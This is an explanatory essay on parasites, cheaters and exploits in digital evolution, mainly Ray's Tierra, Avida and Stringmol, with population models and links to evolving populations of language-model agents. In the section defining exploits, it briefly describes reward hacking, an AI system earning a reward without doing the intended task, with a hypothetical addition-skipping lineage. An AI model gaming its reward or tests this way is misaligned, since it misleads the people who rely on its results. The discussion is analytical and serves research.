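# Parasites, Cheats and Exploits in Digital Evolution, and What They Teach About Populations of Language-Model Agents

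## What digital evolution is, and the terms it uses

Digital evolution is evolution inside a computer. Programs copy themselves, or a larger program copies them. The copies differ slightly from their originals, and some leave more descendants than others. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) include virtual creatures in the field, as well as robots whose controllers evolved in software, but exclude the "wet" branch of artificial life, which looks for new physical substrates.

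Engineers use digital evolution to breed designs, and biologists use it for experiments that would take far too long with animals or plants. The two most important systems for the experimental work are Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, and Avida, which a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) began in 1993. Both contain digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and whose copies can vary and compete. Ray wrote only one self-copying program for Tierra, but programs soon appeared that used other programs' code to reproduce, and later some that took advantage of cooperating neighbours. Researchers borrowed the terms for such behaviour from biology, mainly "parasite" and "cheater". Engineers also saw designs that scored well without doing their job.

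### The three conditions for evolution

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the usual statement of what evolution needs: individuals in a population differ in their traits, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. Lehman and colleagues quote a shorter version by the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "replication, variation (mutation), and differential fitness (competition)". "Replication" here has to include Lewontin's requirement of heredity, since copying supports evolution only if the copies keep their parent's distinctive traits.

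Both versions apply to entities made of any material. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance, and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Natural selection can also happen without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises.

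The program Ray used to start Tierra meets all three conditions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes this ancestor as 80 machine instructions long. It locates its own beginning and end in memory and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of that length and copies its instructions into the block one at a time. A divide instruction turns the block into an independent program with its own simulated processor. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

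The simulator creates variation by flipping about one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When a program is 80 instructions long, roughly one in every 12 to 31 of its offspring carries a copying error. Bits also flip at a slower background rate, and instructions occasionally execute incorrectly. An altered program that can still reproduce copies the alteration too, so the change is heritable.

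Programs differ in reproductive success because the machine has limits. Its memory holds 60,000 instructions. Once it is about 80 per cent full, with some 375 programs in it, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. Programs move up the queue as they age and as they make errors. A program that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more offspring before the reaper removes it.

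*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015), a paper on Avida, describes such populations of artificial organisms as an instantiation of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation of it, meaning that the selection among them is real. The same conclusion applies to Tierra.

A more general word for what evolves is replicator, which the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced to cover genes and anything that behaves like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and the properties he ascribed to replicators: longevity, fecundity and fidelity of copying. For the study of evolution, the definition must also say that differences between replicators pass to their copies. Philosophers still dispute whether evolution requires replicators at all, or only parents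 and offspring that resemble each other. The dispute matters in practice when the offspring is a loose paraphrase of its parent, as can happen when a language model rewrites a text.

### Explicit and implicit fitness

In the most common method in engineering, the experimenter writes an explicit fitness function, a score that decides which candidates reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a horse breeder mating the fastest horses to produce faster ones. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, for example, the experimenter might score each controller by the distance the robot covers before it falls. The computer runs every controller, ranks them by distance, copies the best with small changes and repeats. The controllers do not copy themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gives the similar example of bus timetables, which selection improves but which cannot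 replicate themselves.

Under implicit fitness, organisms compete for processor time and memory space, and their fitness is their success at leaving descendants, not a score. Ray traced the difference to who does the copying. When the simulator copies organisms, its author must set one fixed selection criterion for all of them, but when organisms copy themselves, the traits that help one depend on which others are around. Ray gave the example of an alga before there were grazers, whose success depended on how efficiently it converted sunlight into new cells. Once some variant engulfed its neighbours, traits for capturing cells and escaping capture also affected success, without anyone changing the selection criterion.

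Ray called simulations with preset fitness functions "dead ended". His own runs support a narrower claim, that much of what evolved in Tierra was a response to other programs and was not specified by any score. Ray also acknowledged, quoting the theorist Cariani, that a system generating its own criteria may be of little use for human purposes.

The experimenter keeps a good deal of influence even without a score. In Tierra, a program of length s gets processor time proportional to sᵖ each turn, and Ray chooses the exponent p. Copying a program takes time roughly proportional to s, so the number of copies it can make per turn is roughly proportional to sᵖ⁻¹. Ray can therefore favour short programs by setting p below 1 or long ones by setting it above 1, while at p = 1 length makes no difference.

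### Tierra and Avida

Ray, then at the University of Delaware, built Tierra to synthesise life, as he put it, rather than simulate it. He started with a finished self-copying program instead of trying to reproduce life's origin. He hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of adaptation. Ray ran his organisms on a virtual computer, partly so that they could not spread as viruses and partly because almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. His own language had 32 instructions and tolerated mutation better. Tierra's memory protection had the largest consequences. Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any program could read and execute the code there. The Tierran parasites depended on this because they lacked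 a copying routine and ran a neighbour's.

Avida grew out of Tierra and, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, was created at Caltech in 1993. Its first designers were Chris Adami, Titus Brown and Charles Ofria. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) wanted a system that would run on many processors at once and would not let one successful type sweep the whole population, as tended to happen in Tierra. They put the programs on a grid whose edges join up, where each newborn replaces the oldest program in the immediate neighbourhood. They also rewarded programs for completing tasks. A program that added two numbers correctly received 100 units of processor time, against an average allowance of 30, and intermediate steps such as reading a number brought smaller bonuses. Avida therefore combines implicit fitness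 with an explicit reward, which *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* calls an intrinsic and an extrinsic criterion. By default, no Avida program can read, overwrite or execute another's code, so parasites cannot live as they did in Tierra. According to the Avida page of ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life, Avida had parasites only after Luis Zaman introduced them.

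### Parasites, cheaters and exploits

All three terms describe success at something else's expense. They differ in where the expense falls.

A parasite is a replicator that reproduces by using another replicator, its host, and gives nothing back. It may use the host's code, energy or copying machinery. How much this harms the host depends on the system. Ray observed that parasites in Tierra did their hosts no direct harm except by competing with them, because running a host's copying routine does not use it up. In Avida, a parasite runs on its host's energy, so the host loses energy immediately. A hyperparasite lives off parasites. When host and parasite each evolve in response to the other, biologists call this coevolution.

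A cheater benefits from cooperation without contributing its share, which harms the cooperators. The term applies only where others cooperate, and cooperation has a strict meaning in evolutionary biology. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) defines a trait as cooperative if it raises another individual's reproductive success and evolved at least partly for that reason. For example, bacteria short of iron release molecules that gather it from the surroundings, and all nearby cells can use the iron. A mutant that releases none of these molecules still gets iron and saves the resources needed to make them.

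Biologists describe such situations with a public goods game. Each of N members may put one unit into a common pot, the pot is multiplied by M, and everyone receives an equal share. Each contributed unit returns M/N to its giver, so a member does better by withholding when M/N is less than 1. With ten members and a factor of 3, each gains 2 units if all contribute. If one withholds, that member gains 2.7 units, 0.7 more than if all had contributed, while the other nine gain 1.7 each, 0.3 less. The group's total gain falls from 20 units to 18.

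Leeks and colleagues also give a laboratory test, which asks for three results:

- the suspected cheat grows more slowly than the cooperator when each grows alone;
- it outgrows the cooperator when the two grow together;
- the cooperator does worse in the mixture than it did alone.

A defective form of poliovirus, which packages itself in proteins that intact viruses make, meets all three. Growth curves alone are not enough for the test, because a parasite that uses a neighbour's private machinery could produce the same curves. One must also know whether the machinery evolved partly to benefit others.

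An exploit is a way to score or reproduce that defeats the designer's intention through a fault or gap in the score, the simulator or the test. Many of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected describe exploits, in which evolution satisfied a badly chosen score or took advantage of a software bug. The nearest term in machine learning is reward hacking, which Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, define as achieving a specified reward without performing the task behind it. Because an exploit must go against what the designer wanted, the Tierran parasites were not exploits. Ray had deliberately left the programs' code open to reading and execution, had set no task, and expected the operating system to determine whether relations between parasites and hosts could arise.

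None of these terms refers to motives. Some biologists have objected that "cheating" wrongly suggests conscious intent. Ghoul, Griffin and West (2013), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, defend the word by treating the individual as a maximising agent. Biologists can analyse a bacterium this way even though it does not think. Language-model agents can describe and recognise cheating, but calling their behaviour cheating does not settle what their motives are.

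Suppose that a world like Avida grants extra processor time to any program that outputs the sum of its two input numbers, and that by an oversight the inputs are always 5 and 7. A lineage loses its code for addition and outputs 12 every time. This trick is an exploit because it earns the extra time without doing the addition the designer wanted. The lineage is not a parasite, because it copies itself with its own instructions, and it is not a cheater, because it takes nothing from a shared store. It outcompetes its rivals only as any faster program would.

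Suppose a population shares one copying routine in common memory. Mutations damage the routine, and programs spend a tenth of their time repairing it. This behavior spread because it helped their relatives reproduce. A mutant then stops repairing the routine but keeps using it. The mutant is a cheater because it benefits from the others' repairs without doing any of the work. It is also a parasite because it reproduces using code that others maintain and gives nothing back. Leeks and colleagues accept this overlap and treat cheating as a special form of parasitism.

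Some biologists prefer a narrower definition, under which a cheat must descend from cooperators. An unrelated freeloading program that the experimenter added would then be only a parasite. The narrower definition also counts a bird that lays in the nests of its own species as a cheat, but not a cuckoo, which lays in the nests of other species. The broader definition suits digital populations better because the cooperators lose the same amount either way, and descent becomes hard to establish once programs or agents can copy pieces from one another.

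### Populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, memory and messages. A population is a group of agents that work, trade or compete in a shared setting. Heritable material is whatever passes from parent to offspring and can vary, and several things could fill this role. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, twenty agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. New agents got a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents have energy and limited lifespans, offspring inherit their parent's personality as a list of numbers with random changes. Hintze adds two other candidates, a body of training text and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. An agent that copies its own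 weight file exactly has replicated, but its descendants cannot evolve without variation, another of the three conditions.

Explicit and implicit fitness are also harder to tell apart in this market than in Tierra. Agents leave the population by going bankrupt, which fits Pilgrim and colleagues' account of selection as a product of market dynamics, with no fitness function specified. But the program chooses each new agent's parent from the five most profitable survivors, and a ranking that determines which agents reproduce is an explicit fitness function, even if the agents never learn of it.

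## How parasites and hyperparasites arose in Tierra

Tierra did not rank programs to choose parents. Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor only to check that his simulator worked. According to *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993), he expected to spend years redesigning the machine and writing better programs for it. He first let the ancestor run freely on the night of 3 January 1990. *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992) describes how copies of the ancestor filled the memory, programs of 79 instructions overtook them, and slightly shorter ones followed. Then, on Ray's bar chart of the population, a bar began to grow at 45 instructions, although Ray thought that a program needed about 60 to copy itself.

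His estimate of the minimum was too high. Later runs produced complete self-copying programs of only 22 instructions, so the new program's shortness did not prove that it was a parasite. The proof was its code and its inability to reproduce alone.

### The machine

Tierra's programs lie side by side in a single block of memory, which Ray called the soup. Each program's processor consists mainly of four registers for addresses and numbers, a ten-place stack for storing values temporarily, and an instruction pointer. The pointer holds the address of the next instruction and normally moves forward one place at a time. It can also jump into another program, and the processor then executes the code there.

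Ray designed the machine language to survive mutation. In most machine languages an instruction can include numbers, such as the address to jump to, so the number of distinct instructions is enormous. Ray (1992), in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, estimates that some versions of Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, have ten operations but about 10¹¹ distinct instructions when their numbers are included. Tierra's 32 instructions contain no numbers. They fit exactly into five bits, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. A program has to build any number it needs. The ancestor, for example, makes a 4 by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1 and shifting the bits left twice.

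A jump in Tierra therefore specifies a pattern instead of an address. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve only as the digits 0 and 1 in these patterns. If the digits 0001 follow a jump, the system searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and moves the pointer to the end of it. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind where their surfaces match and need no coordinates. The search can continue past the edge of the program. Ray generally limited it to 200 to 400 instructions, two and a half to five times the ancestor's length. If the search finds no match, the processor records an error and ignores the jump.

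Each program can write only to its own block of memory and to one other block that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and execute code anywhere. A scheduler called the slicer gives the processors short turns in rotation. Newborn programs enter the reaper's queue at the bottom. A program moves up one place when it makes an error, unless the program ahead has made more errors, and it can move down one when it succeeds with either of two difficult instructions. The reaper frees a dead program's memory without erasing the code, which stays in the soup until another program writes over it.

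Besides copying errors, the system flips one bit somewhere in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed, which ensures that no program lasts forever. A flipped bit changes an instruction but never adds or removes one, so a program's length changes only indirectly, for instance when a mutation makes the program miscalculate where it ends.

### From one flipped bit to a parasite

Ray's listing of the ancestor numbers its instructions from 0 to 79:

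| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Beginning marker, 1111 |
| 4–22 | Find the beginning and end of the program and calculate its length |
| 23–39 | Request memory, call the copy procedure, divide, and repeat |
| 40–43 | Marker of the copy procedure, 1100 |
| 44–74 | Copy procedure |
| 75–79 | End marker, 1110, and one closing instruction |

The ancestor calculates its length by searching forward from instruction 16 for the end marker, which occupies instructions 75 to 78. It adds one for the closing instruction and subtracts its starting address to get 80.

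Instruction 42 is the third digit of the copy procedure's marker. A single flipped bit changes that digit from 0 to 1, which turns the marker from 1100 into 1110, the end marker. A program born with this change finds a false end 35 instructions too early and calculates its length as 45. It requests a block of 45 instructions and then calls the copy procedure by searching for 1100. Its own marker no longer reads 1100, so the call succeeds only if a neighbour has an 1100 marker within reach. Ray doesn't mention this, but his listing implies that the mutant already depends on a neighbour, even though its copying code is intact.

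The neighbour's copy procedure copies instructions 0 to 44 of the mutant into the new block. The resulting program has only the first instruction of the copy procedure. It also inherited the changed marker, which is now at its end, so it correctly calculates its length as 45 and its offspring match it. Ray named this program 0045aaa, where the number is the length and the letters are a serial label among programs of that length.

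A copy of 0045aaa reproduces in five steps:

1. It finds its beginning and end, and stores its address and length in its processor's registers.
2. It requests a block of 45 instructions for its offspring.
3. It searches for the marker 1100 and finds one in a neighbouring ancestor.
4. Its instruction pointer moves into the neighbour's copy procedure, which copies whatever the registers specify. They contain the parasite's address and length, so the procedure copies the parasite.
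5. The procedure sends the pointer back to where the call came from. The parasite's processor executes the parasite's own divide instruction and returns to step 2.

Meanwhile, the neighbour's processor continues its own work. Several processors can execute the same code, and the neighbour loses no instructions or turns.

The parasite 0045aaa copies itself faster than the ancestor because it is shorter. In the ancestor's listing, copying takes ten executed instructions for each instruction copied, and everything else takes thirteen. The ancestor is 80 instructions long, so each copy after its first takes 813 executed instructions, which matches Ray's figure. The same calculation gives 463 for the parasite's 45 instructions. If every program gets turns of the same length, the parasite makes about 1.76 copies in the time the ancestor needs for one.

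The mutation rates also explain why parasites appeared so early. In a soup of 375 ancestors, a million executed instructions produce about 1,230 offspring, and copying errors flip the critical bit in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 offspring. Background mutation flips it in one of the 375 living programs about once every eight million instructions. Together, they should produce this mutant about once every 2.7 to 4.5 million instructions. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million instructions.

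### Resistance and a way around it

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated for long periods, and the parasites that kept appearing failed to spread. Ray tested one of these programs, 0079aab, by placing a copy on each side of the parasite 0045aaa. The parasite reproduced a little and soon died out. When he used ancestors instead of 0079aab, the parasite and its hosts persisted together in a stable cycle.

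According to Levy, an immune host resists parasites by omitting the step that leaves its address and length in the registers after it reproduces. A parasite that runs the host's code then loses its own address and length. The ancestor's listing suggests how this could work. Its copy procedure saves three registers on the stack and restores them at the end, because copying counts the length register down to zero. Without the saving and restoring, the procedure would still make one good copy, but it would leave the processor with a length of zero. An immune host avoids this problem by measuring itself again before each copy, whereas the parasite 0045aaa measures itself only once, at birth. Each parasite could then leave at most one offspring, which fits the small amount of reproduction that Ray saw before the parasites died out.

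Levy adds that the extra self-measurement made the host longer and used more processor time. But 0079aab is one instruction shorter than the ancestor, although it may have been longer than its immediate parent.

Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded populations of these resistant hosts. Ray tested fifteen such programs against 0079aab. The first fourteen, 0051aaa to 0051aan, could not invade, but 0051aao entered a stable cycle with the host. It descended from 0045aaa in a single step, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced instruction 39. Ray at first concluded only that the program had some way around the host's immunity. Later, in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994), he reported that parasites can overcome this kind of immunity by remeasuring themselves before each copy, as the hosts do.

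A bit flip could not have inserted seven instructions at once. The most likely source is faulty copying by parasites. Ray found that parasites moved pieces of code from one program to another, and he suspected that they did so because their searches could not distinguish living programs from dead ones or from offspring still under construction. The effect was strong enough for evolution to continue after he switched off all deliberate mutation.

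### The hyperparasite 0080gai

Some hosts didn't just resist parasites but benefited from being parasitised. Ray's example, 0080gai, is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. Ray attributes its effect on parasites to two changes.

The first difference is how the copy procedure ends. In the ancestor, the procedure returns the instruction pointer to whichever program called it. In 0080gai, the procedure sends the pointer to 0080gai's own reproduction loop. This changes nothing when 0080gai is copying itself, because the pointer would have gone there anyway. But when a parasite calls the procedure, the parasite's pointer stays inside 0080gai.

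The second change makes 0080gai measure itself again after every copy. A parasite that uses 0080gai's code first makes one copy of itself, because its processor's registers still hold its own address and length. The processor stays inside 0080gai and runs the measuring code, which replaces those values with the address and length of 0080gai. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 0080gai.

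The hyperparasite 0080gai directly deprives its victim of processor time, because every turn that the captured processor spends on 0080gai is lost to the parasite. The parasite 0045aaa, by contrast, had used only its host's code, which other processors could still execute. In the University of Delaware's Messenger, Ray compared the hyperparasite's action to a neighbour rewiring your electricity supply to the house next door while you go on paying the bill.

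A program like 0080gai can also reproduce alone, so it does not need parasites. When parasites are present, it gets extra processors and drives the parasites to extinction. In the uniform populations that remained, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters later invaded those groups.

Evolving from the ancestor to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions. Ray's laptop ran twelve million an hour, so it would have needed about 83 hours to get that far. Only the first steps can have happened on the first night. Levy reports that hosts and parasites were competing within ten minutes, or about two million instructions.

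### Ecology with mutation switched off

Ray also studied how hosts and parasites affected each other's numbers. For these experiments he set the mutation rates to zero. Parasites scrambled code even without mutation, so he allowed only offspring identical to their parents. He also chose settings that favoured small programs.

Under these conditions the populations of 0045aaa and the ancestor rose and fell in turn. While hosts were common, parasites usually had a copy procedure within reach and multiplied faster than the hosts. As parasites took up more of the memory, hosts became scarce and more of the parasites' calls failed. Each failed call counted as an error and moved the parasite towards the top of the reaper's queue. The parasites died off, the hosts recovered, and the cycle began again.

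Ray likened the pattern to the cycles in the Lotka–Volterra model, which biologists use for predators and prey. With H for the number of hosts and P for the number of parasites, the model is

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − dP

where a, b, c and d are positive constants. Hosts multiply on their own at rate a and decline in proportion to encounters with parasites. Parasites multiply through encounters with hosts and otherwise die at rate d. In the usual reading, bHP counts prey that predators have eaten. Nothing eats hosts in Tierra. Their losses come from the reaper, which removes programs to make room as the parasites' offspring fill the memory. The equations are therefore a rough guide to the cycles rather than a description of the mechanism.

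Ray also tested whether parasites affect how many kinds of host can coexist. He had already run pairs of self-sufficient programs of different lengths against each other. Programs of lengths 79 and 80 coexisted in a small, exactly repeating cycle. A program of length 93 died out against one of length 79 after about six million instructions. A program of length 89 died out in under one million because it needed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to reproduce.

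Ray then started a community with hosts of twenty different lengths. After 30 million executed instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite 0045aaa added, fifteen host lengths remained after 30 million instructions, along with the parasite. Ray suggested that the parasite was acting as a keystone species, one whose presence allows many others to persist.

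Ray's *Diversity* (1995) describes a theory that could explain such an effect. When several kinds of algae compete, the best competitor tends to exclude the rest. A herbivore that prefers the most common alga keeps any one kind from excluding the others. This explanation does not easily apply to the parasite 0045aaa. Grazing removes algal cells, but a host in Tierra loses nothing when a parasite executes its code, so it is unclear how the parasite would hold back the most common host in particular.

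The parasite may only have slowed the hosts' competition. The 30 million instructions included those that the parasites' processors executed. If parasites used half of them, the hosts had only as much time to exclude one another as in a run of 15 million instructions without parasites. More hosts would then have survived when Ray counted them, even if the parasite did nothing to protect the weaker ones. Ray reported one run of each kind and counted the survivors at one point. A longer run, or a comparison after equal numbers of host generations, would show whether the parasite had a lasting effect or only delayed the exclusion.

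### Is 0045aaa a parasite at all?

Many biologists call an organism a parasite only if it harms its host, and a commensal if it benefits without doing harm. Ray combined the terms in his 1991 paper, writing of "obligate commensal parasites", where "obligate" means that they cannot reproduce without a host. In 1994 he classed the relationship as commensal because it was "not directly detrimental to the host".

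0045aaa is clearly a parasite if the definition does not require harm. It has no copy procedure, so it has nothing the host could use in return. Ray showed that dependence can also be mutual. He cut the ancestor into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but each supplied the code the other lacked, and together they formed a stable population. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved without intervention.

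If a parasite must also cause harm, whether Tierra's parasites qualify depends on whether competition counts as harm. Their offspring take memory and processor time that hosts could have used, but this affects all hosts, including those whose code the parasites never execute. A self-sufficient program of 45 instructions would have had the same effect. The population cycles show that the parasites depended on their hosts, because a self-sufficient competitor would not have collapsed when the ancestors became rare, but they do not prove direct harm.

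The absence of direct harm also makes the spread of resistance harder to explain. Levy writes that evolution quickly rewarded any mutation that made a host harder to use, but a host that merely stops a parasite from reproducing saves no processor time. It benefits only from having fewer parasites to compete with, and its susceptible neighbours benefit equally. Resistance could still spread if the benefit fell mostly on the host's relatives nearby, or if resistant programs had some other advantage. Ray's tests establish that 0079aab resisted 0045aaa, but not that it became common for that reason. The spread of 0080gai doesn't present this difficulty, because each processor it captures produces extra copies of it.

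Ray had left every program's code open for other programs to execute, so the parasites did not have to break into anything. The course notes *EvoSec 2025W Lecture 8* (2025) consider Tierra as a model of computer security. They say that Tierra has the mechanisms of an arms race, but that its programs have no trust relationships to violate, apart from a rudimentary form of trust among the social ones.

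### How much Ray had built in

Some scientists doubted that the parasites had arisen independently of Ray's design. In *Life, but not as we know it* (Highfield, 1993), the Oxford theoretical ecologist Robert May said he found the work stimulating but wondered whether its conclusions were "inadvertently built into the program". Ray replied that he was not clever enough to have built in such a rich ecology, and that he had not designed the ancestor so that its mutations would lead to these communities.

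The record supports Ray's account. He wrote no parasite, and he gave no reward for using another program's code. The ancestor was a test program, and the machine was his first design. In his documentation for the Tierra Simulator (1998), he called the original machine "very poorly designed, except with respect to the features that make it evolvable".

Those features, however, made parasites possible. If Ray had protected programs from execution as well as from writing, or had stopped each search at the edge of the program, 0045aaa, which had no copy procedure of its own, would have failed to call another program's and left no offspring. The open search also made the language more tolerant of mutation. Levy explains that a program with a damaged marker could often still reproduce because the surrounding memory held plenty of matching ones.

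Mutation produced the parasites that Ray studied, but the experimenter had to write the predator used in *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, a dissertation that used Tierra to study predation. This predator survived and reproduced on processor time taken from its prey. Which relationships appear without an experimenter's help depends both on what Tierra's rules permit and on what mutation can easily produce.

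The ancestor's layout made 0045aaa easy to produce by mutation. The markers for the copy procedure and for the end of the program, 1100 and 1110, differ by one digit, so a single flipped bit can turn the first into a false end. The shortened program stops just after that marker and keeps everything it needs to measure itself, request memory and make the call. It loses only the copy procedure, which any neighbour can supply. If Ray had marked the copy procedure with 1011, the pattern he used for its exit, the same change would have needed two flipped bits. His choice of patterns made this parasite likely to appear within minutes, though nothing suggests that he had parasites in mind.

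Ray's settings also affected whether parasites could flourish once they existed. Levy quotes him as saying that selection at first favours efficiency "towards the size bias we set up". With equal turns, the parasite reproduces about 76 per cent faster than the ancestor. If turns are proportional to a program's length, the parasite gets only 45/80 as much time as the ancestor and reproduces about 1 per cent more slowly, though it still takes up less memory.

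The limited evidence from Ray's runs fits this calculation. Small parasites proliferated when the settings favoured small programs, while settings that favoured large ones usually led to steadily longer programs. In his long runs without a size bias, programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for at least 178 million executed instructions before much longer ones replaced them. But Ray examined the ecology in detail only in communities where small size was an advantage. His results therefore show that parasites arise readily and do well under that bias, but provide much less evidence about how common they would be without it.

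None of these choices specified the later adaptations. The slicer gave no bonus for capturing a processor, and Ray learned how 0080gai captured one by reading its code, which he had not written. Levy reports that parasites also appeared within a few million instructions in subsequent runs, and Highfield reports that researchers at Oxford had independently verified Ray's work. In 1994 Ray wrote that parasites evolve very quickly, but that immune hosts appear only in some runs and hyperparasites only sometimes.

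## Whether parasites are inevitable among self-copying programs

Parasites appeared in Tierra within minutes, but Ray had left every program's code open to the others, and his settings often favoured short programs. Some biologists make a broader claim, that parasites arise in any evolving population of replicators. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue for this in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*. They note that nearly all cellular organisms carry genetic parasites such as viruses, and ask whether a replicator could exist that no parasite can use.

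### The argument

Koonin and colleagues consider a replicator that encodes a replicase, the machinery that copies it. The replicator also carries a recognition signal, a stretch of sequence that the replicase looks for before it starts copying. In known organisms this signal is much shorter than the genes for the machinery. The argument has four premises:

- Copying machinery can act on sequences other than its owner's, because a replicase copies whatever carries the signal.
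- A sequence can lose the code for the machinery and keep the signal, because the two occupy different places.
- Shorter sequences copy faster and use less material.
- No recognition is perfect, or at least none stays perfect.

If all four conditions hold, mutation will eventually produce a sequence that has the signal but not the machinery, and this sequence will multiply faster than the complete replicators around it. Parasites can therefore invade a population that has none. Tierra was even more vulnerable because its copy procedure checked no signal.

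The premise about recognition is the hardest to defend. A replicase could in principle check the entire sequence, so that any loss of replicase code would also spoil the signal. Koonin and colleagues accept that this would keep parasites out, but argue that it cannot last. While there are no parasites, a full check uses resources and brings no benefit, so replicators that check less will outcompete those that check everything. Parasites can then exploit the replicators that check less.

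They put the trade-off into an equation. Let q be the factor by which a parasite copies faster than its host. A defence of strength e divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e and the host's by 1 + αe, where α measures the defence's cost. If both decay at the same rate, the defence keeps out a rare parasite only when

(1 + e)/(1 + αe) > q

If a host has 80 instructions and a parasite has 45, q is about 1.78. With α at 0.1, the defence must cut the parasite's copying rate by about 49 per cent, which slows the host by about 9 per cent. If α is above about 0.56, no defence is strong enough, because the left-hand side cannot exceed 1/α, which is then less than q.

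A defence can therefore work if it places a small enough burden on the replicators that carry it. It becomes unstable once the parasites are gone, because the burden remains. But Koonin and colleagues write that regular invasions would maintain the defence. A population in which mutation keeps producing parasites might therefore stay protected, with parasites arising often but never spreading.

One of the paper's reviewers, Eric van Nimwegen, agreed that parasite-free states are hard to stabilise but disputed part of the reasoning. Koonin and colleagues link the burden of defence to the minimum energy needed to erase information. Van Nimwegen replied that replicators dissipate energy whenever they copy themselves, and that evolution need not minimise this. He also suggested two possible gaps in the argument. Working recognition signals might be so isolated from one another that small mutations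 cannot lead from one to the next, or perfectly defended replicators might coexist with imperfectly defended ones that sustain the parasites. Koonin and colleagues answered that they do not claim a mathematical proof.

Their paper is a thought experiment, so they did not observe any parasites. A parasite is by definition a sequence that keeps the recognition signal but lacks some of the replicase code. As evidence that such sequences evolve, they cite test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, in which RNA molecules shrank until little but the signal was left.

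### Two illustrative models

What happens after an invasion depends on how the hosts reproduce. The two models below illustrate this but omit most of what happens in any real system. Hosts occupy a fraction x of the available space and parasites a fraction y, which leaves free space s = 1 − x − y. Every new copy needs free space, and hosts and parasites both die at rate d. The copying rate is a for hosts and a higher rate, b, for parasites.

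Suppose that hosts also need other hosts to copy them, as a molecule does if it can copy its neighbours but not itself:

x′ = x(axs − d)

y′ = y(bxs − d)

The ratio of parasites to hosts then grows at the rate (b − a)xs, which is positive as long as any hosts and free space remain. Hosts and parasites cannot coexist at steady numbers, because axs and bxs would both have to equal d. Hosts become too scarce to meet one another, their population collapses, and the parasites die out after them. With a = 1 and d = 0.2, hosts alone would fill 72 per cent of the space. Once they fall below about 28 per cent, they cannot recover even if every parasite disappears.

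Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, analysed the equations of Koonin and colleagues, which have the same structure with a defence added. They found no stable coexistence, since either the defence eliminates the parasite or the whole system collapses. When they changed the parasite to take its resources from the host instead of depending on free capacity in the environment, the two could coexist for intermediate values of q, with populations that either settled at steady levels or rose and fell in a lasting cycle.

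A different change, this time to the hosts, has a similar effect. Suppose that hosts copy themselves, as Tierra's ancestor does:

x′ = x(as − d)

y′ = y(bxs − d)

Parasites now increase relative to hosts only while x is greater than a/b. With a = 1, d = 0.2 and b = 80/45 (the ratio of the ancestor's length to that of the parasite 0045aaa), the populations settle at x ≈ 0.56 and y ≈ 0.24, with a fifth of the space empty. If parasites become more common than this, they find too few hosts and decline again.

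In this model, a parasite can also fail to invade. Without parasites, hosts fill 80 per cent of the space, so a parasite's attempts to copy itself fail a fifth of the time, and it must copy at least 1.25 times as fast as a host to compensate. A parasite of 70 instructions copies only 1.14 times as fast, so it would die out. The threshold in Tierra was probably lower, because its template search could reach several neighbours.

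### Parasites in Stringmol

*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) studies programs that copy each other in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry, which is a simulation where programs behave like molecules. Each program is a string of symbols. Two programs bind where their sequences match, and the position of the match determines where execution starts. The hand-written replicator copies its partner one symbol at a time and releases the copy. Occasional errors change, insert or delete a symbol.

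Earlier Stringmol experiments, in which any string could meet any other, rapidly ended in extinction as faster-copying parasites evolved. The model of mutually dependent hosts predicts this outcome. In the 2021 experiments, the strings occupied a grid of 12,500 cells and could bind only to neighbours. Each of 20 runs began with 100 copies of a replicator 65 symbols long. Short parasites appeared almost at once, and the population died out in 12 of the runs before two million timesteps.

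The team identified parasites by what they did, not by their length. They took pairs of strings from the runs, switched mutation off and ran each reaction both ways round. String P counted as a parasite of R if R copied P but P did not copy R. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021), in *What is a Parasite?*, explain that parasitism is a property of a reaction, not of a string, since a parasite of one replicator may itself replicate another.

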